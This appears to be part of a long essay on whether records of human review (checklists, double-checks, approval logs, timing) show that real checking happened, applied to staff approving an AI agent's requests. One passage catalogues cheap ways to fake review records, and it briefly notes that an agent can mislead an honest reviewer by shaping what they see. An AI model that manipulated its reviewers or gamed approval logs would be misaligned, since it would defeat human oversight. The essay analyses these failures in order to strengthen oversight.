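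A recorder on the jet stored a copy of its flight data on a removable card. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) that the card held 303 hours of data, including 176 takeoffs by the same two pilots over nine months. The pilots made a complete check before only two of the 175 takeoffs that preceded the accident. Before another 16, they made a partial check, moving only one or two of the three sets of surfaces. They skipped the complete check 173 times, which NTSB gives as 98%, though it is closer to 99%.

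The pilots seem to have done the check less often over time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists their takeoffs, and the only two complete checks were in the first 14. Eight of those 14 takeoffs had at least a partial check, compared with 10 of the next 161. This fits the NTSB's suggestion of "procedural drift", in which people who repeat a check for years without it catching anything come to see it as unimportant. The two pilots had almost 30,000 flying hours between them.

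The company's paperwork showed few signs of a problem. Its manual required pilots to complete every checklist and threatened to dismiss those who wilfully ignored procedures. Outside auditors passed the company in 2010 and 2012. The 2012 auditors didn't watch a flight, because none was scheduled, and relied on the pilots' annual simulator tests as evidence that they used checklists properly. One of the two men in the cockpit was the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure that crews followed procedures.

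A freelance pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times several years earlier told investigators that the captain did a complete control check before each of their flights. That may well be true. The captain could have been more careful with someone he hardly knew, or lost the habit later.

The accident shows that an auditor who relied on a manual, a simulator test and a colleague's honest memory could be badly wrong. It isn't an example of a false attestation, because the pilots didn't sign a form before each flight.

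### Why the flight data is strong evidence

Pilots do the check by moving the controls. The aircraft's sensors measure the position of the control surfaces throughout the flight, so the check automatically leaves a trace that is hard to produce without doing it, and nobody has to remember to write anything down.

Most of the records the shop could keep are weaker than this, because a reviewer can tick "filter checked" without opening the filter. A pilot who pushes against a locked control will also probably feel that something is wrong, whereas a reviewer can overlook a missing condition without any such signal.

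But nobody looked at the flight data until after the people on board had died. The company had no programme for monitoring flight data. Anyone who had read the card a month earlier could have seen that the crew almost never did the check.

### 143,756 business flights

After the accident, NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, to find out how common the problem was. NBAA's report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff*, covers flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types from 2013 to 2015.

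| Check before takeoff | Bedford jet, 175 takeoffs before the accident | Business aircraft, 143,756 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 (1.1%) | 118,375 (82.34%) |
| Partial | 16 (9.1%) | 22,458 (15.62%) |
| None | 157 (89.7%) | 2,923 (2.03%) |

The Bedford crew were far worse than average, but crews elsewhere still failed to complete the check on more than one flight in six. The true rate across business aviation could be higher, because the study could include only operators that already collected flight data, and NBAA says just 1% of business operators had a monitoring programme. However, unclear instructions may explain some of the partial checks, since NBAA found that manufacturers describe the check in different ways.

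The NTSB's preliminary report came out two weeks after the accident. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% after it. NBAA calls this a 50% drop, although it is 47.5%. Part of the drop comes from an unusually high figure of 6.29% in January 2013. Without that month, the earlier average would be about 2.6%, assuming each month had a similar number of flights.

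The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. The rate fell to a low of 0.91% about five months after the accident, but was back at the three-year average of 2.03% by the end of 2015. The share of flights with a partial check didn't change significantly. Overall, crews failed to complete the check on 17.66% of flights up to the final accident report in September 2015, and on 17.58% in the three months after it. Some crews may have gone from skipping the check to doing part of it, but the totals aren't enough to confirm this.

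### What anonymous data can't explain

NBAA's team had data that didn't identify the crews, so it could count the missed checks but couldn't ask the crews why they missed them. The data can't show whether crews forgot, were in a hurry, thought the check was pointless, or believed they had done it.

It also can't show how many crews were responsible. The subheading of *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) attributes the problem to "nearly one-fifth of business aviation pilots", but the study counted flights, not pilots. If all 379 aircraft flew equally often, the same 17.66% could come from 67 aircraft whose crews never completed the check and 312 whose crews always did, or from every crew skipping part of it about one time in six. In the first case, somebody should speak to the 67 crews, whereas in the second the checklist may need to change.

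Knowing who skipped a check doesn't always explain why, either. The NTSB knew who had flown the Bedford jet and thought they had skipped the check intentionally, but it could only guess at their reasons because both pilots had died. Some airlines keep the data anonymous to managers but let one trusted person, often from the pilots' union, contact a crew in confidence to ask why. The shop could do the same if its log showed that people were approving deletions without checking for refunds.

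### Surgical checklists in Ontario

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist is a form with 19 items to tick. The operating team goes through it in three stages: before the anaesthetic ("sign-in"), before the first incision ("time-out") and before the patient leaves the room ("sign-out"). In a 2009 study, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced the checklist, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

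*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same benefit across a province. It compared 109,341 operations in the months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with 106,370 operations afterwards. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

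Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. Typically, a coordinator at the hospital, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the checklist.

The result could mean that the checklist does less good than the earlier studies suggested, or that many teams ticked the boxes without doing what the boxes described. The hospitals' figures can't show which is right, because they would be close to 100% either way. Urbach and colleagues say that poor adherence might explain the lack of an effect. They cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, though probably in large part because the patients with incomplete checklists were different to begin with.

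The editorial published with the Ontario study also cast doubt on the reported compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a reply published as The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t*, a researcher from the 2009 study wrote that British hospitals had reported almost universal adoption, but observers found that teams followed the critical elements in only 9% of cases.

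The reply also argues that the study was too small to detect the effect it measured, which is partly right. The 95% interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the data rule out anything like the halving seen in 2009 but not a modest benefit. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in the later group.

### What the cameras saw

Some operating theatres now have a recording system called the OR Black Box, so researchers can compare the form with video of the same operation. In two small studies, this comparison gave very similar results.

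Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, studied 45 gynaecological operations in one theatre. According to the medical records, teams completed 89% of the checklist items, but video showed that they completed 47%. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, examined the time-out stage in 212 blood-vessel procedures at one centre. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the items, but reviewers saw them complete 46.8%. Reported and observed completion clearly differed for every item except the patient's name. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out, and less thorough when they did.

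These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly a tick indicates that an item was completed. If staff in the second study ticked every item they completed, they must also have ticked about 92% of the items they didn't complete (48.7 of 53.2 percentage points). A tick is therefore at most 1.09 times as likely for a completed item as for a skipped one, which makes it almost useless as evidence. The same calculation for Møller and colleagues gives 1.26. Both estimates treat each study's averages as shares of the same set of items, which may not be exactly true. A missing tick could be much more informative.

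Staff sometimes falsify records, but a gap like this can arise without falsification. A nurse who fills in the whole form at the end of the pause may believe that the team covered everything. The video may also miss checks. If a nurse silently confirms that the patient has had antibiotics, a reviewer could count that item as skipped. The team was supposed to say it aloud so that everyone heard, but the patient still got the antibiotics.

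Ticks are more reliable for broad questions than for detailed ones. In all 45 operations that Møller and colleagues studied, the team held a sign-in and a time-out. *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* covers 7,243 recorded operations at seven North American centres, and teams held a time-out in 98.4% of them. A tick beside "time-out held" would nearly always have been accurate, but it wouldn't have shown what happened during the time-out. Similarly, a tick beside "request reviewed" would be accurate for the shop's nine-second approval without showing what the reviewer examined.

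Teodor Grantcharov, one of the researchers in the gynaecology study, founded the company that makes the OR Black Box, so he has a commercial interest in showing that paper records are unreliable. The results are still plausible, given the British observations and the Dutch hospital's 39%.

### Two signatures on one medicine

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. The second nurse is supposed to calculate the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. But the first nurse may say "that's 5 millilitres, can you check it?", and the second may agree, after which both sign just as they would after an independent check.

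Westbrook and colleagues measured the difference in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). Observers at an Australian children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them:

| What the observers saw | Doses |
|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 (1.0%) |
| "Primed" check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second | 3,296 (92.5%) |
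| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) |

A manager counting double-checks would have found 93.5% compliance. A manager counting independent ones would have found 1%.

The required double-checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nearly all of these checks were primed, so the result is very little evidence about independent checks, and the 36 doses that were checked independently are too few to test separately.

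Nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which double-checking was optional, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may have paid more attention to a check they had decided was worth doing, or they may have chosen to check in situations that were already safer, and observation alone can't show which.

The shop might reasonably ask for two approvals before a large deletion. But a second reviewer who opens the request and sees "12,480 inactive accounts, approved by Maria" is primed to approve it before reading the filter. Software can prevent this by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has entered their own, much as DOCUEVAL hides the AI's evaluation.

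### When a claim of human review fell apart

Sometimes the time spent is enough to discredit a signed review. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims in which the test or treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and that company doctors signed the denials. According to internal records ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors could submit 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

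An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is so low that it nearly shows how each claim was handled, which averages usually can't do. At that rate, 1,000 claims take 20 minutes, so a doctor who spent ten minutes on each of two claims would have had no time left for the other 998. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that the system handled routine, low-cost claims and sped up payment. That is an argument that these claims didn't need a doctor's careful review, but it doesn't show that a doctor carefully reviewed them.

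Uber dismissed drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and it argued in court that specialist staff had reviewed the cases. The review mattered because the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects them. A Dutch district court accepted Uber's argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic.

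The ruling means that a company relying on human review may have to prove that the review had substance, and can lose if its records show only that a person took part. The shop's four-line entry would be a weak defence in such a case. The ruling doesn't establish that nobody at Uber read the drivers' files.

In malpractice cases, lawyers can compare a hospital's audit log with what a clinician remembers or wrote in the notes. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York court ordered a hospital to hand over its log to a plaintiff who wanted to know how involved a supervising emergency doctor had been in a patient's care. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered another hospital to produce part of a log, partly so that the patient's lawyers could check whether the records they had received were complete and unaltered.

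Both decisions were about access to the log, and neither found that a clinician had given a false account. But a log could help to discredit a clinician's account. For example, a surgeon might testify that they studied a scan before operating, while the log shows that their login was first used to open it two hours after the operation.

### Approvals that could leave their own trace

For some agent requests, the shop could get a record close to what the flight recorder provides. The reviewer would do the check inside the approval software, on the exact data in the request, and the system that ran the check would record the result.

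| Request | Check that leaves a trace | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 12,480 accounts | Count the refunds pending on that list | The list breaks a rule that nobody thought to query |
| Delete accounts that a backup can restore | Restore ten of them to a test database | Others fail to restore |
| Pay a supplier | Type the bank account number from the contract before the software reveals the agent's | The contract is out of date or forged |
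| Change the structure of a live database | Run the change on a recent copy and compare the tables | The copy differs from the live version |

In each case, a tick box would be easier to build but much less useful. A reviewer can tick "Backup confirmed" whether or not a backup exists, but restoring ten accounts from the backup requires it to exist.

The trace should come from the database or payment system, because the agent's own answer would be no better than an attestation.

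The reviewer may still misread the result, as some participants did in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The software can reduce this risk by comparing the result with the expected one and stopping if they differ, for example if it finds 312 refunds instead of zero.

If the shop can specify a check in advance, the software might as well run the query itself. A working block is safer than a check that people stop doing after a few months.

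The Bedford jet had such a block, but it didn't work. A mechanism linking the gust lock to the throttles was meant to stop them from moving more than 6 degrees while the lock was on. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved between 18 and 24 degrees, enough to let a jet accelerate down the runway. The US aviation regulator had approved the design after reviewing three engineering drawings, without a functional test. The NTSB concluded that a mechanism that stopped the throttles at 6 degrees would most likely have prevented the accident.

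The shop should test its block by sending it a deletion that includes a customer with a pending refund. It should also review the traces regularly, since the Bedford recorder held nine months of warnings that nobody read. A weekly count of deletions approved without a refund query would be enough to start with, and it doesn't need to include names.

Other approvals can't work this way. Suppose the agent drafts an apology to the 312 customers and asks someone to approve the wording. A careful reviewer might read it three times and decide that it is fine without producing any result that a machine could record. The shop can still ask for a signature, but it should label the button "I have read this" rather than "Verified", because the reviewer can honestly attest only to having read the draft.

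## Does being recorded make reviewers more careful?

A log could be worth keeping if reviewers are more careful when they know about it, even if it is weak evidence of how well they reviewed a request. People often change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after studies in the 1920s at the Hawthorne factory near Chicago.

Colonoscopy is probably the best test of whether this works for inspection, because hospitals can measure both how long doctors look and how much they find. The doctor pushes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, and does most of the inspecting while pulling it back out. The withdrawal time is how long the pulling out takes. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that are harmless at first but can turn into cancer. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection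 rate:

```
adenoma detection rate = patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma / patients examined
```

A laboratory checks which growths are adenomas, so doctors can't raise their rate by claiming to have seen more. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each increase of one percentage point in the rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination.

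### Slower doctors find more

*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (2006) compared 12 experienced doctors at a large practice in Illinois. When there were no growths to remove, the doctors' average times to withdraw the scope ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Those who averaged six minutes or more found growths, mostly adenomas, in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for faster doctors. Six minutes has long been the standard minimum, and according to *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement*, American guidance recently raised it to eight.

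*Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* reports the same pattern in 31,780 examinations. Doctors found adenomas in 7.7% of the fastest quarter of examinations and 36.5% of the slowest quarter.

Finding more growths may partly explain why some doctors take longer, because removing a growth takes time. Careful doctors might also both take longer and notice more, in which case making a careless doctor slow down would achieve little. NEJM Clinician raised this question about the early studies, and answering it requires changing how long doctors take and counting what they find.

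### Five tests of timing

For *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (2016), Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues in Basel had nurses secretly time seven experienced doctors with stopwatches for four and a half months. The researchers then told the doctors and continued the timing for another four and a half months.

Two American studies looked at hospitals that openly began timing colonoscopy withdrawals. In *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008), a hospital asked all 42 of its doctors to take at least seven minutes. Nurses recorded the times, and the hospital told doctors how often they complied. In *Effect of simply recording colonoscopy withdrawal time on polyp and adenoma detection* (2010), a hospital started recording the time, and researchers compared the five months before with the five months after.

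In *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008), doctors at the Illinois practice combined a minimum withdrawal time of eight minutes with specific techniques for careful inspection. *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,027 patients to a withdrawal of six or nine minutes, with doctors using a timer to adjust their speed.

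| What changed | Withdrawal time | Detection before, or with less time | Detection after, or with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors learned that nurses were timing them (Basel) | Median rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes | Adenomas in 21.4% of patients | 36.0% |
| Hospital set a seven-minute minimum | Compliance rose from 65% to almost 100% | 48 polyps per 100 examinations | No significant change over 23,910 examinations |
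| Hospital started recording times | 11.0 minutes afterwards, unknown before | Polyps in 37.7% of examinations | 41.2%, not a significant change |
| Practice set an eight-minute minimum and taught technique | At least 8 minutes required | Growths in 23.5% of patients | 34.7% |
| Researchers assigned nine minutes instead of six | Set by a timer | Adenomas in 27.1% of patients | 36.6% |

The Basel times and the 11.0-minute figure are for withdrawals without polyp removal. "Polyps" includes harmless growths as well as adenomas, so the detection figures in different rows aren't directly comparable.

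The randomised trial is the best evidence that more time can cause doctors to find more, and a second trial supports it. In *Reduced Adenoma Miss Rate With 9-Minute vs 6-Minute Withdrawal Times*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2022) had doctors inspect each of 733 people twice, once for six minutes and once for nine, in random order. The first inspection missed 36.6% of the adenomas when it lasted six minutes and 14.5% when it lasted nine.

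Neither trial shows that recording makes doctors more careful, because the doctors in both groups knew about the timing. The relevant evidence is in the rows about Basel and the two American hospitals, where the results conflict.

### Why the results disagree

One likely reason is that the Basel doctors had much more room to improve. Of their withdrawals without polyp removal, 85.3% took less than six minutes before they knew about the stopwatch and 13.0% did afterward. At the American hospital with the seven-minute rule, doctors already met the minimum in 65% of examinations, so the policy could bring at most about a third of examinations up to it.

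The policy might have little effect. In the randomised trial, three extra minutes raised the adenoma detection rate by 9.5 percentage points, or about 3.2 points a minute. If the policy added one minute to 35% of examinations, detection would rise by only 1.1 points at that rate. The comparison is loose because the hospital counted polyps, not patients with adenomas, but a gain of that size would be easy to miss. The hospital that simply recorded times probably had even less to gain, since its doctors were averaging 11 minutes when they found nothing.

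Technique may matter too. The Illinois practice aimed for two minutes in each segment of the bowel, according to NEJM Clinician, whereas a doctor could meet the seven-minute rule by rushing through the difficult bends and spending longer on easy sections. Under the Illinois protocol, doctors who averaged at least eight minutes found growths in 37.8% of patients, while those who averaged less found them in 23.3%, very close to the practice's overall rate before the change. The protocol may have helped only the doctors who followed it, or those doctors may already have been better at finding growths.

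Time is also a better guide if it excludes moments without a usable view of the bowel. Zhang and colleagues describe software that subtracts those video frames. Doctors found adenomas in 37.5% of examinations with at least six minutes of usable viewing and 19.0% of those with less. Usable viewing time resembles active viewing time for an agent's request and has the same weakness.

A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist recommends measuring withdrawal time when a doctor's detection rate is too low, but not treating the time as a goal in itself. That seems sensible, since the extra minutes in the randomised trial helped less experienced doctors most, raising their detection rate from 23.5% to 36.8%.

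### How much of the Basel gain came from being watched

Vavricka and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of knowing about the stopwatch from the effect of inspection time. In their statistical model, knowing about the stopwatch was the strongest predictor of finding an adenoma, with 4.4 times the odds (95% interval 2.2 to 8.7). Doctors who knew may have inspected more carefully as well as more slowly, which would fit the idea that monitoring affects more than what is measured.

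The model is weak evidence for that conclusion. When time was analyzed alone, each extra minute of withdrawal without polyp removal was associated with 29% higher odds of finding an adenoma. In the full model, each extra minute was associated with 39% lower odds, which would mean that looking longer made doctors worse at finding adenomas. This kind of reversal often happens when a model contains several measures that rise together, as time and awareness did in Basel. The separate figure of 4.4 for awareness is therefore hard to trust. Comparing the two periods without adjustment gives about twice the odds.

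The periods also differed in other ways. They were equally long, but the doctors did 355 of the study's examinations in the first and only 203 in the second. If they were less busy in the second period, they could have taken more care even without a stopwatch. But a smaller share of the patients in that period were men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the mix of patients may have hidden some of the improvement.

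*Nationally Automated Colonoscopy Performance Feedback Increases Polyp Detection* (Catlow, Sharp and colleagues, 2024) describes a large British trial that shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. A national database automatically recorded colonoscopies by 541 doctors at 36 English centres. Doctors at 19 randomly chosen centres got a monthly email with the number of polyps they had found, a comparison with other doctors and a personal action plan.

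By the ninth month, doctors who got the emails were finding 115 polyps per 100 examinations, up from 98 at the start, after adjustment for the kinds of patients they saw. Doctors at the comparison centres also improved, from 88 to 104, so the first group's rise alone would overstate the effect of the emails. Over the whole nine months, the adjusted count was 7% higher with the emails, with a 95% interval from 1% lower to 14% higher.

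The emails probably helped. Doctors who got them found a polyp in a larger share of examinations, a statistically significant relative increase of 10%. They didn't take longer, averaging 4.9 minutes compared with 5.4 in the other group, a difference that disappeared after adjustment. But they more often gave patients a drug that relaxes the bowel, which the action plan could recommend. If the emails helped, they seem to have done so by changing the doctors' technique.

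Since the database recorded everybody, the trial measures what feedback adds to recording. It can't show what recording achieves alone.

### Whether the effect lasts

Vavricka and colleagues followed the doctors for only four and a half months after telling them they were being timed, so they couldn't tell whether the improvement lasted. Doctors may pay attention to the timing for a few months and then forget about it.

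In the three months after the emails stopped in the trial by Catlow and colleagues, the adjusted polyp count was 9% higher among doctors who had received them, slightly more than the 7% difference while the emails were arriving. There were too few examinations in those three months to rule out chance. Catlow and colleagues report that the improvements did not last, but these figures don't clearly show that.

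The effects of training may last longer than the effect of the novelty of being watched. *Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection* describes a Dutch trial in which doctors learned to recognise a kind of growth that is easy to miss, and their improvement persisted through five years of follow-up. They evidently hadn't learned this from being monitored, even though all Dutch doctors who do colonoscopies already knew that their results were monitored and that they could lose their accreditation if they fell short.

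### Cameras, observers and warnings

Stronger forms of observation have also had mixed results. In *The impact of video recording colonoscopy on adenoma detection rates* (2012), a clinic announced that it would record every colonoscopy on video. The adenoma detection rate rose from 33.7% to 38.5%, which could easily be chance, but doctors found significantly more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. The extra polyps at the hospital that started recording times also seemed to be mostly small ones that weren't adenomas. Doctors who know that someone is checking may remove more of everything, much as a reviewer might start refusing harmless requests to look careful.

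A person in the room may have more influence than a camera. In *A25 MEASURING THE OBSERVER (HAWTHORNE) EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION RATES* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023), a research assistant in Montreal watched and filmed 327 colonoscopies and wrote down each step. Doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of these patients, compared with 28.3% of 360 patients whose colonoscopies nobody observed. The study wasn't randomised, but the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 50% higher in the observed group after adjustment for other differences.

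Whether doctors expect anyone to watch the recording probably matters too. The Philippine Star's *Colonoscopy quality up during video recording* (2012) describes a pilot study in which quality scores rose for all seven doctors once they knew about the camera. It was unclear whether scores would fall if the doctors decided nobody had time to watch. The Bedford pilots are a discouraging example, since they skipped their checks in a jet whose flight recorder data nobody at the company read.

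Software can instead respond during the inspection. Zhang and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a program that warned doctors when they withdrew the colonoscopy camera too fast. *Real-time quality systems improve adenoma yield during colonoscopy*, from Becker's ASC, reports that doctors found adenomas in 58 of 355 patients with the program (16%) and 27 of 349 without it (8%). *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy* describes a later trial with 1,076 patients that compared speed warnings with AI that marks possible growths. Using both worked better than the AI alone, but not significantly better than the warnings alone.

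This is some support for warning the shop's reviewers about evidence they haven't opened before they approve an action. The warning would come in time to save the accounts, and it wouldn't depend on a manager reading the log later.

### Answering for the process or the result

A reviewer who knows about the log also has to consider how the shop will use it. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. Judging reviewers by whether they opened the filter is process accountability, and judging them by the share of seeded errors they catch is outcome accountability.

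Holding reviewers accountable for their process rather than their outcomes sounds fairer, since even a careful reviewer can be unlucky. It can also produce better decisions, but this seems to depend on the task. In three experiments reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), people made judgments from several clues. Those accountable for their process did better when each clue simply added to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another.

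The deletion is closer to the harder kind, because an idle account is safe to delete only if the shop owes the customer no money.

The most relevant comparison may be a ten-month tournament in which people predicted political and economic events. The organisers scored some randomly chosen forecasters on accuracy, some on process and some on both. The process score counted forecast updates, cited links and clicks on news stories, because these had correlated with accuracy in earlier years. It also included other forecasters' ratings of their reasoning. The combined forecasts of the group scored on accuracy had an average error of 0.28, where zero is perfect, compared with 0.30 for the group scored on both and 0.33 for the group scored on process.

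Clicking on news stories was a sign of a good forecaster, but rewarding people partly for clicking didn't produce better forecasts than rewarding them for being right. Withdrawal time may work in a similar way. However, the differences between individual forecasters were small, and the process group wrote explanations that persuaded more readers to change their forecasts, which an organisation might value if it wants reviewers to learn from one another.

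Forecasters also found out several times a month whether they had been right. The shop's reviewers would rarely find out unless the shop used seeded errors. Without seeded errors, outcome accountability might mean blaming whichever reviewer happened to receive the bad deletion.

Telling people that they are accountable may not make them more careful. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights with automated equipment that sometimes failed. Making some of them formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

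### From one long inspection to many short ones

The colonoscopy results give the shop some reason to tell reviewers about the log, particularly if they now review requests very quickly. The size of the benefit is much harder to predict, because approving agents' requests is different work from performing colonoscopies.

A colonoscopy is one inspection lasting several minutes, so adding three minutes is practical. In Basel, the median withdrawal without polyp removal became 62% longer. The same increase would lengthen the shop's nine-second approval to just under 15 seconds, still far less than the 55 seconds needed to read all five items. Adding the full 2.8 minutes to each request would take almost 19 hours a day for 400 requests, or 56 minutes for 20.

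Doctors who look harder are also often rewarded by finding something. Once they knew about the stopwatch, the Basel doctors found an adenoma in more than one patient in three. If only one agent request in a hundred is bad, a reviewer could take extra care all morning and find nothing, so the effect of being recorded might wear off faster than it would for doctors.

More time also helps the doctor in a way that it doesn't help the reviewer. Pulling the camera out slowly lets the doctor look behind folds that can hide a growth, but looking at the shop's filter for longer doesn't reveal a missing condition. Knowing that the software records refund queries might therefore help the reviewer more than knowing that it records seconds. Meta's Eyeball Time is safer in this respect because the company used it to guard against rubber-stamping, not as a target for reviewers to reach.

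Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still missed most of the dangerous commands. There was no unobserved group to compare them with, so observation may still have had some effect.

The shop could measure the effect with seeded errors. Each reviewer would work some weeks with an interaction log and some without, in random order, and would know which weeks were logged. The shop would then compare the share of seeded errors they caught with and without the log. Unlike the Basel experiment, this wouldn't require secretly recording anyone's reading, because the comparison uses only the errors caught.

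If logging raised the catch rate from 15% to 25%, the shop would need roughly 250 seeds in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the results were independent. Ten people each handling 400 requests a day, with 1% of them seeded, would see the required 500 seeds in 13 working days. The shop should still run the experiment for several months, because a new log might make people careful only until they get used to it.

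## How records of review are faked or gamed

Telling reviewers about the log may make them more careful, but it also shows them what to fake. If the shop's software counts how many seconds the filter is on screen, a reviewer can leave it open without reading it. Workers in aircraft factories, prisons and nuclear plants have recorded checks they never did, and some of these cases also show how the false records were discovered.

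### Who gains from a misleading record

A reviewer with 400 requests to get through mainly saves time by faking a record of review. A manager may want every request cleared within the hour, or good coverage figures for the team. A firm may need to convince a regulator or a court that people supervise its agents. An attacker wants the log to show an ordinary, valid approval, as it would have in the Bybit theft.

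Reviewers and managers can interfere with a review record at different points. Most reviewers can't edit the log, but they can generate false activity for it to record. A manager can pressure whoever signs. Ryan's *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* reports that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, found that a Boeing employee had pressured an authorised representative to approve an aircraft that didn't meet the standards. If the representative had given in, the approval would have carried a genuine signature even though the aircraft didn't qualify for it.

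The firm has the most control because it chooses what its software records. It may not need to make any false entries, since it could raise its coverage figures by shortening the list of items that count toward them.

An agent that influences what the reviewer sees can also mislead an honest reviewer. The record then accurately shows a careful review, even though the approval was wrong.

### What is cheap to fake

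The table compares the records that the four views recommend.

| Record | Cheap way to fake it | What is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Signed approval with a display record | Sign without reading | A signature without the reviewer's key |
| Time on screen | Leave the filter open and keep the mouse moving | More hours than the day contains |
| Items opened, scrolled or marked as viewed | Click through them, or let a script do it | The server's own record of sending each item |
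| Gaze record | Look at the filter while thinking about lunch | Looking at the filter from another room |
| Written reason | Copy an old one, or have an AI write it | A reason that cites a result others can reproduce |
| Questions, checks and changes | Run the same harmless query every time, or make a pointless edit | A query that would expose an error in this request |
| Result on seeded errors | Refuse everything, or learn to recognise the seeds | Catching unfamiliar seeds while approving harmless requests |

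The last two kinds of record are the most robust, because the easiest way to produce a convincing one is often to do the work. Suppose a lazy reviewer has an AI write a query for each request, and runs it only to look diligent. If the query counts pending refunds, it still returns 312 and the software can stop the deletion, whereas padding the viewing time would not stop it.

A reviewer could use an AI to find seeded errors, but since they don't know which requests contain them, they would have to run it on every request, and their organization would probably welcome that. A manager could fake the results more easily, by planting obvious errors or warning the team.

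### Imitating activity

In 2024, Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees of its wealth and investment business over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. The bank's regulatory filing doesn't make clear how they did it or for how long (Pringle, 2024, *Wells Fargo has fired a bunch of employees*). Devices or programs that simulate a user's activity to keep a computer awake, known as "mouse jigglers", sell for $4 to $40, according to Banking Dive.

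A jiggler would defeat all the rules for removing idle time. One that clicked every four seconds would satisfy even Epic's five-second limit, so a reviewer who left for two minutes would get credit for two minutes of reading. The software could look for suspiciously regular clicks, but a slightly better jiggler would vary them. The dismissals show that some employees fake activity and that employers sometimes find out, but not how many employees get away with it.

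In code review, a short script can tick every "Viewed" box in a GitHub pull request at once, and programmers share such scripts online. Many of these scripts have an innocent purpose, such as marking hundreds of machine-generated files that nobody needs to read. Afterwards, the progress bar looks the same as if someone had gone through every file.

Requiring reviewers to type a reason is no better. Doctors in the study by Wright and colleagues often typed nonsense to get past a drug warning, but an auditor could at least see that the text was worthless. An AI that reads the shop's request could write "Checked the filter against the two-year inactivity rule, no concerns" in about a second, and word it differently each time. Required reasons may therefore become weaker evidence of review as AI makes fake ones more convincing.

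### Whether time is hard to fake

In Aviator's interview *The Science Behind DAT, Meta’s Productivity Metric* (2025), by contrast, Moritz Beller, who researches software engineering at Meta, calls time one of the least gameable measures. DAT, or Diff Authoring Time, is the total time an engineer spends producing a code change. Beller argues that engineers can easily inflate the amount of code they write. He says they can't fake time without hurting themselves, because they don't want to spend longer on a change, and adds that there are only 24 hours in a day.

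Beller is talking about writing code, where extra time makes an engineer look slow. Reviewers have the opposite incentive if their employer wants careful reviews, because extra minutes look like extra care. Adding those minutes also takes little effort if the reviewer can answer email in the meantime.

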